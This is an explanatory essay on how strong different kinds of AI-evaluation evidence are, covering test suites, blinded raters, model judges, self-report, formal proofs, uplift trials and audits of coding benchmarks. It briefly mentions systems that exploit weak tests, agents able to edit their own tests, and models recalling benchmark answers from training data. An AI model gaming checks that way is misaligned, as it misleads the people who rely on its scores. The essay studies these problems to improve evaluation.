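# How strong is the evidence in AI evaluation? Executable outcomes, blinded human raters, model judges and self-report compared

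## The four kinds of evidence and what makes one stronger than another

AI evaluation assesses what an AI system can do and how well it has done a given piece of work. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators have begun to require evaluations too. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of certain general-purpose models to carry out evaluations but gives little guidance on what an evaluation must contain. Anyone who reads that a system did a task well therefore has to ask what kind of evidence supports the claim.

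Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in a web shop that makes customers pay twice if they click the payment button twice. The agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The company can run the shop's test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code produces the expected results. It can show the patch to a maintainer, a programmer who looks after this code, without telling her who wrote it. It can ask another language model whether the patch is good. Or it can read the agent's own summary, in which the agent claims that everything now works.

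The test run gives an *executable outcome*, a result that comes from running something or measuring the world rather than from anyone's opinion. A proof checker's verdict, the final state of a database and a laboratory measurement are also executable outcomes. The maintainer is a *blinded rater*, a person who scores work without knowing which system or person produced it. The other model is a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares a model's output. Using a judge other than the model under test is called *cross-model adjudication*. The agent's summary is *self-report*, which covers what a system states about its own work or behaviour and what its users state about its effect on them. El Filali and Bedar recognise three "pillars" of evaluation (automated benchmarks, human evaluation and model judges) but leave out self-report. It should be included because a user in a hurry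 may read only the summary.

### Validity, reliability and wrong verdicts

A score has *validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines an evaluation as valid for some property, such as coding ability, when the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores. A score has *reliability* if repeated or independent scoring gives the same result.

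A score can be reliable without being valid. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its problems come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those that had the site in their training data, so the scores reflect memory of particular solutions. Collecting more problems from the same site would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Reliability is still necessary for validity, because scores that vary at random cannot measure anything. In the web shop, the company could run the test suite a hundred times with identical results and still learn nothing about the bug if no test clicks the payment button twice.

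*Ground truth* is the fact that makes a verdict right or wrong. Here it is whether a customer can still pay twice. Sometimes the fact is easy to establish. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a function that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which must return 5 for 15 and 20. Often, though, evaluators must use a stand-in, such as an answer that experts recorded in advance, and for some tasks even the stand-in is in dispute. Huyen asks, for example, what "good" would mean for an essay. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the best way to validate a benchmark of reasoning is to compare it with a trustworthy measure of reasoning, but nobody would need the benchmark if such a measure existed.

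A check can disagree with ground truth in two ways: it can accept bad work (a *false pass*) or reject good work (a *false fail*). For example, the tests might accept a patch that disables the button on the website after one click but leaves the phone app unchanged. They might also reject a good patch because an error message isn't worded exactly as they expect. A false pass lets the bug reach customers, while a false fail discards a sound patch and makes the agent look worse than it is. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it is worth asking for the two rates separately.

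### Cohen's kappa

When nobody has the ground truth, evaluators commonly ask whether two raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two maintainers each pass or fail the same 100 outputs, with these results:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **First rater fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

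They agree on 80 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.80. But each of them passes 80% of everything, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the code. Two raters handing out passes at that rate independently of each other would both pass an output with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

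kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. Our two maintainers, who agreed on four outputs out of five, have covered little more than a third of the distance between them. (Kappa also depends on what share of the outputs is good to begin with, which complicates comparisons between studies.)

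Researchers use the statistic when they want a model to replace a person. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), for example, used it to compare three language models' ratings of answers to competition-level mathematics problems with those of 19 undergraduates, to find the model set-up closest to human raters. *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health, reports chance-corrected agreement for several pairings. Practising clinicians trained on the same written scoring criteria agreed with one another at 0.77, and model judges agreed with one another at 0.78. Both figures measure reliability. *VERA-MH* assesses validity separately, as whether the model judges can replace the clinicians, using the agreement between clinicians and judges, which was at least 0.77. This test of validity depends on how good the clinicians' own verdicts are, because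 judges that match them will also have any blind spot the clinicians share.

### Four criteria

What makes one kind of evidence stronger than another? Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that the strength of an evaluator is proportional to a product:

strength ∝ independence × reliability × world-grounding

Because the factors are multiplied, an evaluator that scores close to zero on one of them is weak however well it does on the others. Li sees this problem in a language model's evaluation of its own output, where the judging and the generating are so highly correlated that there is almost no independence. The formula is schematic, since nobody has measured the factors or given them units, but it is a reasonable place to start.

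For comparing the four kinds of evidence it helps to split the matter slightly differently, into four criteria.

- **Independence from the system judged.** Do the mistakes of the check have other causes than the mistakes of the work?
- **Difficulty of faking.** How hard is it to get a good verdict without doing good work? A check can be independent and still easy to fool. Li rates systems that automate whole research projects as prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people or systems optimise for it, since a system can learn to produce what reviewers reward in a paper without producing better science.
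- **Repeatability.** Would the same work get the same verdict tomorrow, or from another rater of the same kind?
- **Closeness to what we want to know.** How long is the inference from the verdict to the question that prompted the evaluation?

The scores below are judgements about the typical case and not measurements.

| | Independence | Difficulty of faking | Repeatability | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
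| **Executable outcome** | High, if someone other than the agent wrote the check | High, if the agent cannot alter the check or tailor its work to it | High | High for "does it run correctly?", low for "is the code clear?" |
| **Blinded rater** | High | Medium: a polished surface can sway a reader | Medium | High where the question is what competent people would accept |
| **Model judge** | Low to medium: a different system, but often with similar training | Low to medium | Medium: the verdict can change between runs | Medium: stands in for a person's judgement |
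| **Self-report** | None | None: a claim of success costs nothing | Low: a second request can bring a different account | Usually low, high for experiences that only the reporter has |

Executable outcomes rank highest on independence, difficulty of faking and repeatability, followed in the customary order by blinded human raters, model judges and self-report. Human raters and model judges hardly differ in repeatability. Huyen points out that a model judge can give different scores when run twice with the same instruction, but human raters also disagree with each other, and the two are level in the *VERA-MH* figures. Human raters rank higher because they are more independent and probably somewhat harder to fool. Executable outcomes deserve their high marks only when the tests are sound, since some tests are faulty and some systems exploit them.

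The order can reverse when a lower-ranked kind of evidence is closer to the question. If the company wants to know whether the patch will still be easy to work with in two years, the maintainer's opinion is closer to that than passed tests are. If it wants to know whether the agent has made its programmers' work less tiring, it has to ask them, because a test suite can't measure that.

Physical measurements have the same limit, as Li shows with A-Lab, an automated laboratory that plans and carries out the synthesis of inorganic compounds. After a published correction and much discussion, the defensible claim is that A-Lab made a set of target compounds according to specified criteria, which is narrower than the widely repeated claim that it discovered 43 new materials. Establishing that any of the compounds was new requires correct identification of the crystal phases, a search of databases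 of known materials and independent review by specialists. The robots produced real experimental results, which are about as solid as evidence gets, but experts still had to judge whether the compounds were new.

### Evidence hierarchies in medicine

The idea of ranking evidence by kind comes from medicine, where researchers have proposed more than 80 hierarchies. Most sort studies by design. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), which describes an AI system for psychiatric research, adapts the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's hierarchy. Level I is evidence from at least one well-conducted randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Level II-1 covers controlled trials without randomisation. Level II-2 covers cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who do not. Level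 II-3 covers time series and striking uncontrolled results. Level III, the lowest, covers descriptive studies, clinical experience and expert opinion.

The ladder ranks study designs by the errors they rule out. In a cohort study, patients who chose a drug may do better because they were healthier from the start, and randomisation removes that explanation. Evidence about AI can be ranked on similar grounds. A test that the agent did not write keeps the verdict from merely repeating the agent's own mistake, and blinding keeps the maintainer from judging the work by its author's reputation.

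The main objection to ranking evidence by study design is that the rank doesn't show how well a particular study was done. A small randomised trial that lost half its patients may deserve less trust than a careful cohort study of a hundred thousand people, but a reader who knows only the ranks would trust the trial more. Similarly, three superficial tests of code rank above the careful judgments of five maintainers who don't know who wrote each piece.

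Medicine's best-known response is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which methodologists and clinicians began to develop in 2000. Study design determines the initial rating, with evidence from randomised trials starting at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Graders then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, publication bias or indirectness, which means that the patients or outcomes studied differ from those of interest. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large or grows with the dose.

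Researchers have already applied these methods to AI evaluation. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, uses a software agent to write its scoring criteria. The agent looks first for clinical guidelines, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials and finally observational sources, and annotates each conclusion for risk of bias, consistency and directness.

GRADE's reasons for marking evidence down also apply fairly easily to the web shop. A passed test suite would start high. It would lose a level for risk of bias if the agent had permission to edit the tests, and another for indirectness if the tests cover the website but the complaints come from the phone app. A general claim about the agent that rested on a dozen bugs would lose a level for imprecision. It seems to me that the ladder should be read the same way for AI, with the kind of evidence setting a presumption that the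 particulars can overturn. Somebody has to judge those particulars, though, and two graders may judge them differently.

### Two rankings for AI from 2026

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) ranks checks by where their ground truth comes from. The scheme, called Verification Autonomy Levels, is based on who declared the condition that a check tests, what a pass guarantees and over what range that guarantee holds.

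| Level | Source of the ground truth | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem text or code | The output matches the rule |
| L2 | Objective ground truth, known-correct labels or an independent source | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | One property, encoded so that a program can always decide it | Also that no answer is missing, for that property |
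| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same throughout the domain |
| L5 | Any property whatever | Impossible to achieve |

An example from Yin's mathematics experiments shows the step from L2 to L3. A problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. The check passed because substituting 2 into the equation confirmed it, and 0 was never tested. Solving the equation with a program and comparing all its solutions with the proposed set revealed the omission. Testing more candidates by substitution could not have guaranteed that. Open-world questions, such as a diagnosis or a factual claim, cannot be encoded for a program to solve in this way, and Yin holds that L2 is the highest level they can reach.

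This scheme places model judges at L0, along with self-report. Yin calls an answer from another language model "external but not independent" because the two models' errors have a common mechanism. Some executable outcomes rank lower for the same reason. If the coding agent wrote the tests, the condition comes from the system under test, and running the tests faithfully does not help. A blinded maintainer would presumably count as an independent source and reach L2, the same level as a good test suite. The scheme separates checks that rest on something outside language models from checks that do not, but it leaves much of the usual ranking undecided. This division may be too sharp, because the errors of different models can overlap to different degrees, and researchers can measure how much.

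Yin stresses that a level also does not measure accuracy. One of the paper's tests used NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source software for screening a language model's inputs and outputs. Its input and output filters both rely on a language model's judgement and are both at L0, but the input filter stopped two kinds of attack in all 30 runs of each, while the output filter stopped neither kind in any run.

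The scheme comes from a single-author preprint by Yin and has had little testing. Four model raters who applied the written procedure without seeing Yin's answers agreed with one another at a kappa of roughly 0.77 to 0.84, up from 0.445 under a vaguer first version. Agreement between a model rater and Yin stayed at 0.43 to 0.55. No independent human raters have tried the scheme. Yin accepts that agreement among models shows only that the procedure is reproducible, which follows from the scheme itself.

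*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) compares AI verification today with evidence-based medicine before it had standard hierarchies, and proposes two ladders of evidence, each running from weakest to strongest. The first is for internal validity, which is whether a system's behaviour results from its intended design. Its levels are standard metrics such as accuracy on a fixed dataset (I1), checks at every stage of development (I2), formal proofs and inspection of the system's logic (I3), and causal tests combined with measures of robustness and uncertainty (I4). The second is for external validity, which is whether the behaviour carries over to real use. Its levels are simulations (E1), public benchmarks (E2), trials in realistic settings (E3), tests that connect a system's inner workings with its outcomes (E4), and continuous monitoring after release (E5).

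With two ladders, the same evidence can rank high on one and low on the other. Maghool and Ceravolo rate a comparison with a control group I4 for internal validity, because it lets researchers attribute a bias to the system, but only E1 to E2 for external validity, because it takes place under experimental conditions. A study that follows a system for months gets I2 and E5. HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a computer scores by running tests, is entirely an executable outcome, yet it ranks at E2, below a trial with real users, because the external validity ladder ranks evidence by the criterion of closeness alone.

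The paper presents the ladders as a first attempt, built mainly for detecting bias, and they still have problems. The text mentions a level I5 that is missing from the table. Placing E4 above E3 implies that tests with access to a system's inner workings always tell us more about real use than a trial in a realistic setting, but it is unclear why this should be so. Neither ladder includes model judges, although Huyen counts them among the most common methods of evaluating AI in production.

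## Executable outcomes: how they are checked and why they rank first

The web shop's test suite is one kind of executable outcome. Evaluators also compare answers with a key, inspect a database after an agent has worked on it, run proofs through a checker, check whether forecasts come true, and measure what happens to people who use a system. A pass guarantees different things depending on the kind of outcome.

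### What a pass guarantees

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a recorded one. If the key for a competition problem gives 42 and the model's last line is 42, the model passes. A matching answer is correct only if the key is. A match also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because two errors can cancel out and a random guess among four options is right one time in four. Evaluators have to decide which differences to ignore, because a strict comparison would fail a model that wrote 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

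For code, the evaluator runs tests like the web shop's but hides them from the model while it works, so that it cannot write code that handles only the tested inputs. Huyen reproduces a problem from HumanEval that asks for a function to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program that compared only neighbouring numbers would fail two of the problem's seven tests. A program that dropped minus signs would treat −1 and 1 as the same number but still pass all seven, because none contains a negative number. Passing guarantees correct output on the tested inputs, but correctness on any others is an inference.

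Many coding scores also allow several attempts. HumanEval's measure, pass@k, takes k programs per problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one passes the tests. A model that solves five out of ten problems with three attempts at each has a pass@3 of 50%. The score tends to rise with k, but a user needs tests to pick out the program that works, so pass@1 is more relevant than pass@10 for a user without them.

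When an agent acts on an environment, the evaluator can ignore what the agent writes and look at what it changed. Huyen mentions an agent that has to book a restaurant table. A check could search the booking system for a reservation for two at eight on Friday. A pass guarantees that this record exists when the check runs. The check will miss a second booking the agent made under the same name, or another customer's reservation it cancelled, unless it also looks for those changes.

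A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules. Lean, the most important checker here, lets an author leave a step unproved by writing "sorry", so evaluators also require that the code contain no "sorry" and add no axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof). A pass then guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's standard axioms in every case it covers, which is a stronger guarantee than any set of unit tests can offer.

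A forecast becomes an executable outcome when the date arrives and the event has or has not happened. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it when the model makes its forecast. A single result is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because a model that gives an 80% chance of rain may have forecast well even if the day stays dry. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. A good score means that the probabilities fitted events on those questions over that period.

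Measurements on people or laboratory samples can be as reliable, but an instrument reading shows only that the sample had some property, within the instrument's error. To claim that an AI system caused the result, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Randomised trials, discussed below, provide that comparison.

### The argument for first place

Suppose two agents submit the same patch to the web shop, one with a confident explanation and the other with none. The test suite gives both the same result because it only runs the code. A human or model reader might rate them differently because of the explanation. To get a better result from the tests, an agent has to change the work itself or exploit a weakness in the check, as some systems do.

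The check's mistakes also have different causes from the model's, which is what Yin requires of an independent check. If a model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, a second model trained on much the same text may do the same and approve the code, but a test that requires 1 March to follow 28 February 1900 will fail the code however many models share the mistake. This independence matters more than a check's average accuracy. A check that misses bad patches at random might let through a tenth of them, but one that misses the particular mistake this model keeps making can let through most of them.

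Anyone who has the patch, the tests and the same software versions can rerun the check, so nobody has to take the evaluator's word for the result. When a test wrongly passes or fails a patch, someone can find the faulty line, show why it is wrong, correct it and rescore all the earlier outputs, as auditors of the coding benchmark SWE-bench have begun to do. A reader's mistaken impression can't be corrected this way. Publishing research code also lets other people find errors in it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors.

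These are good reasons to trust the verdict, but all four can hold even when the specification is wrong and the check tests the wrong thing.

Executable outcomes also have a practical advantage, because checking them often takes far less work than doing the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Evaluators can also create an asymmetry by doing work in advance. Reading somebody's code for errors is tedious, but once a programmer has written a thorough set of tests, checking each new program takes seconds. An answer key makes solutions to a competition problem similarly quick to check.

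Wei also gives cases without the asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. One of his examples of the asymmetry seems too generous. He suggests that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works properly, though a team of engineers took years to build it. A layperson can see that photos load but can't confirm that no sequence of clicks will ever expose somebody's private messages. Confirming that a program handles a particular case is usually easy, but confirming that it handles every case can be harder than writing it, especially if the program's author had a reason to hide something.

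### Formal proof and the meaning of the statement

Formal proof is the best kind of executable outcome because it covers every case. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Lean can check every step, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

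A small mistake in writing a theorem in Lean can make the statement false. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so somebody who wrote "natural numbers" and forgot to exclude 0 would have written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept a short refutation of that statement, and the refutation would be valid but have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

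Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. That is usually much less work than refereeing a long proof, so formalisation is still very useful despite this gap. If a model writes the statement and nobody reads it, the overall guarantee is only as strong as the model's unchecked claim that the statement is right. Yin rates one such system, Safe, at L4 (a proof system for a whole domain) for its proofs but at L0 (self-declaration) for its statements.

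Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no program can close the gap in general. They say that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so a careful reader or a good model may still translate most ordinary theorems correctly.

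Their examples show that the formal proof can also differ from the written one. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the right factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a reader who heard that Lean had verified "the proof" would have trusted the faulty written argument.

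Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time even when the flow starts smooth. The company published a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper relies on four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. For an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and want the paper to go through ordinary peer review. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

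The mismatch hardly matters for deciding whether the model solved the problem, provided the formal statement is right. But it matters a good deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, because the computer checked a different argument from the one they are reading.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Many of the proofs had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

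Within two days, three manuscripts had been removed after experts found a significant error, and others needed corrections to flaws that invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, counted 719 manuscripts still online at the end of October and found that fewer than half had their main result checked in Lean. Infobae puts the share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked.

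The release therefore contains evidence of two very different strengths. For the 42% or so, the main remaining task is to confirm that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The others have only a written argument, and nothing outside the model supports it until specialists check it.

The manuscripts also do not provide a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI selected the results it considered significant enough to publish and did not release the prompts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. A checked proof shows that the model solved one problem, but calculating how often it solves problems of that kind requires counting the failures too.

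OpenAI brought in outside specialists for a result it announced later in October, a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a minimum running time for any algorithm that solves certain logic problems. Inc. Russia reports that the company released the argument with a Lean version and that three complexity theorists agreed to examine it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so few people are better placed to judge whether the formal statement matches it.

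### Randomised trials of AI use

Proofs and test suites show what a system can produce, while a randomised trial can test whether people do better work with it. The trial assigns access to the system by chance, as a medical trial assigns treatment, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from the access. The trial counts as this kind of evidence only if its outcome is executable. Working time, which the evaluation organisation METR measured in a trial with software developers, and laboratory readings both qualify, but a teacher's mark on an essay does not.

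Kelly and colleagues list ways such a trial can go wrong. Members of the control group may secretly use AI, the provider may update the model halfway through, or the sample may be too small to detect a realistic effect. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for novel causal claims.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with biological laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work on a set of tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before assessment, so assessors did not know which group a sample came from.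 The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

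Other results suggest a modest benefit. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish them. Nine completions are too few to prove that models gave no help.

The trial also tested a forecast by subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They had expected 27.0% of the participants with models and 12.0% of the others to complete the sequence. Both figures were too high, and the large advantage the forecasters predicted did not appear.

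These results come from mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Developers have since released far more capable ones, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also used some judgement in defining success, lowering the threshold for one task after the trial had ended, though before they knew who had been in which group.

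On computer-based tasks the benefit was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without models on biology questions and coding problems. With models, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Both studies used executable outcomes, but their participants and tasks differed, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of moving from computer-based to laboratory work. It does show that predicting laboratory results from answers to questions would have been risky.

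### Costs, and questions with no executable answer

A check takes work or money to set up before it can be run with little effort. For code, someone has to write the tests. For the laboratory trial, researchers had to pay 153 people, who attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in all. The paper appeared six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. A stricter significance threshold of the kind Kelly and colleagues recommend would require even more participants.

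Some executable checks take too long to be useful. Wei gives the example of someone who proposes a diet of only bison and broccoli. The idea takes a moment to state, but finding out whether the diet is good for people in general would take years.

Other questions have no executable answer. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of OpenAI's manuscripts as AI rubbish, Infobae reports, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Lean can't check whether a paper is well written, gives due credit or proves an interesting theorem. Similarly, a program can check the length of a book summary, but not whether it conveys what matters in the book.

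An evaluator who leaves such questions out may miss what matters. Huyen compares developers who build only what they can measure to someone who looks for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there. The remaining scores may also mislead. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He argues that training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and when a check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and shows which of two solutions is better. Convenient benchmarks have most of these properties. If he is right, models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score, and a high score on those tasks will tend to overstate how well the same model does on others.

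## Faulty tests and systems that game them

The harm from false passes and false fails depends on how often the tests produce them and on how much of the tested work is good.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at fixing bugs like the one in the web shop, and 300 of its patches are correct. The tests wrongly fail 5% of the correct patches and wrongly pass 10% of the 700 bad ones, so 285 correct patches and 70 bad ones pass. The company sees 355 passes, a rate of 35.5%, when only 30% of the patches are correct. About one in five of the patches it accepts is bad, even though the tests classified 915 of the 1,000 attempts correctly.

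With the same tests, the share changes a great deal as correct work becomes rarer or more common:

| Correct attempts out of 1,000 | Attempts that pass | Share of passes that are correct | Share of fails that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 865 | 99% | 33% |
| 600 | 610 | 93% | 8% |
| 300 | 355 | 80% | 2% |
| 100 | 185 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 117 | 16% | 0.1% |

When a model solves only 2% of a benchmark's problems, five out of six of its passes are wrong solutions that the tests accepted. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results come from healthy people. For a very capable model, nearly all passes are correct, but a third of apparent failures are correct solutions that the tests rejected.

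Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true rate from the observed one:

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate) = (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30

Evaluators seldom know these rates, and the correction also assumes they are the same for every model. That assumption fails when only some models exploit the tests.

### Audits of two coding benchmarks

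SWE-bench takes its problems from bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human fix and breaks nothing that worked before. Those tests can be unfair, since they were written to check one particular fix. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

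OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faults remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked whatever they flagged. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not request. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults, so OpenAI's headline claim that all 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions is slightly stronger than its breakdown supports.

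One problem asks for a change that makes a code-diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the problem description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail before the tests checked what the code does.

The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, and faulty tests can cause such failures. If the other 362 problems in the benchmark were all sound, 16.4% of the whole would be flawed, and a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a gain of a few more points would have been hard to interpret.

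METR got a more reassuring result on false fails when it asked maintainers of three of the projects to read 31 rejected patches, covering 27 problems. They found wrongly rejected work on only one problem. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a good patch and METR asked whether these particular patches were good. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons. And with only 27 problems, the true rate could be close to a fifth. (False passes look more common, since the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed.)

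In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but this could be too low because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

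Good work could fail because the tests were too strict, or because the prompts were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two groups. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. That range counts only tasks where good work fails, so it fits OpenAI's higher total reasonably well.

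Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the audit makes the higher figure look odd. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unmarked, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of those. In the remaining 36 or more, the model met requirements that were hard to infer from the prompt, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the answer.

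### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its problems come from the same public code that developers use to train models.

To check whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model graded how much the replies revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem text for at least some problems. Gemini gave the description and the fix in detail when prompted with only a problem's identification number.

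This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much of any score came from memory. A model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may still work the problem out in an ordinary run. Better evidence on that point comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, and added it for that reason.

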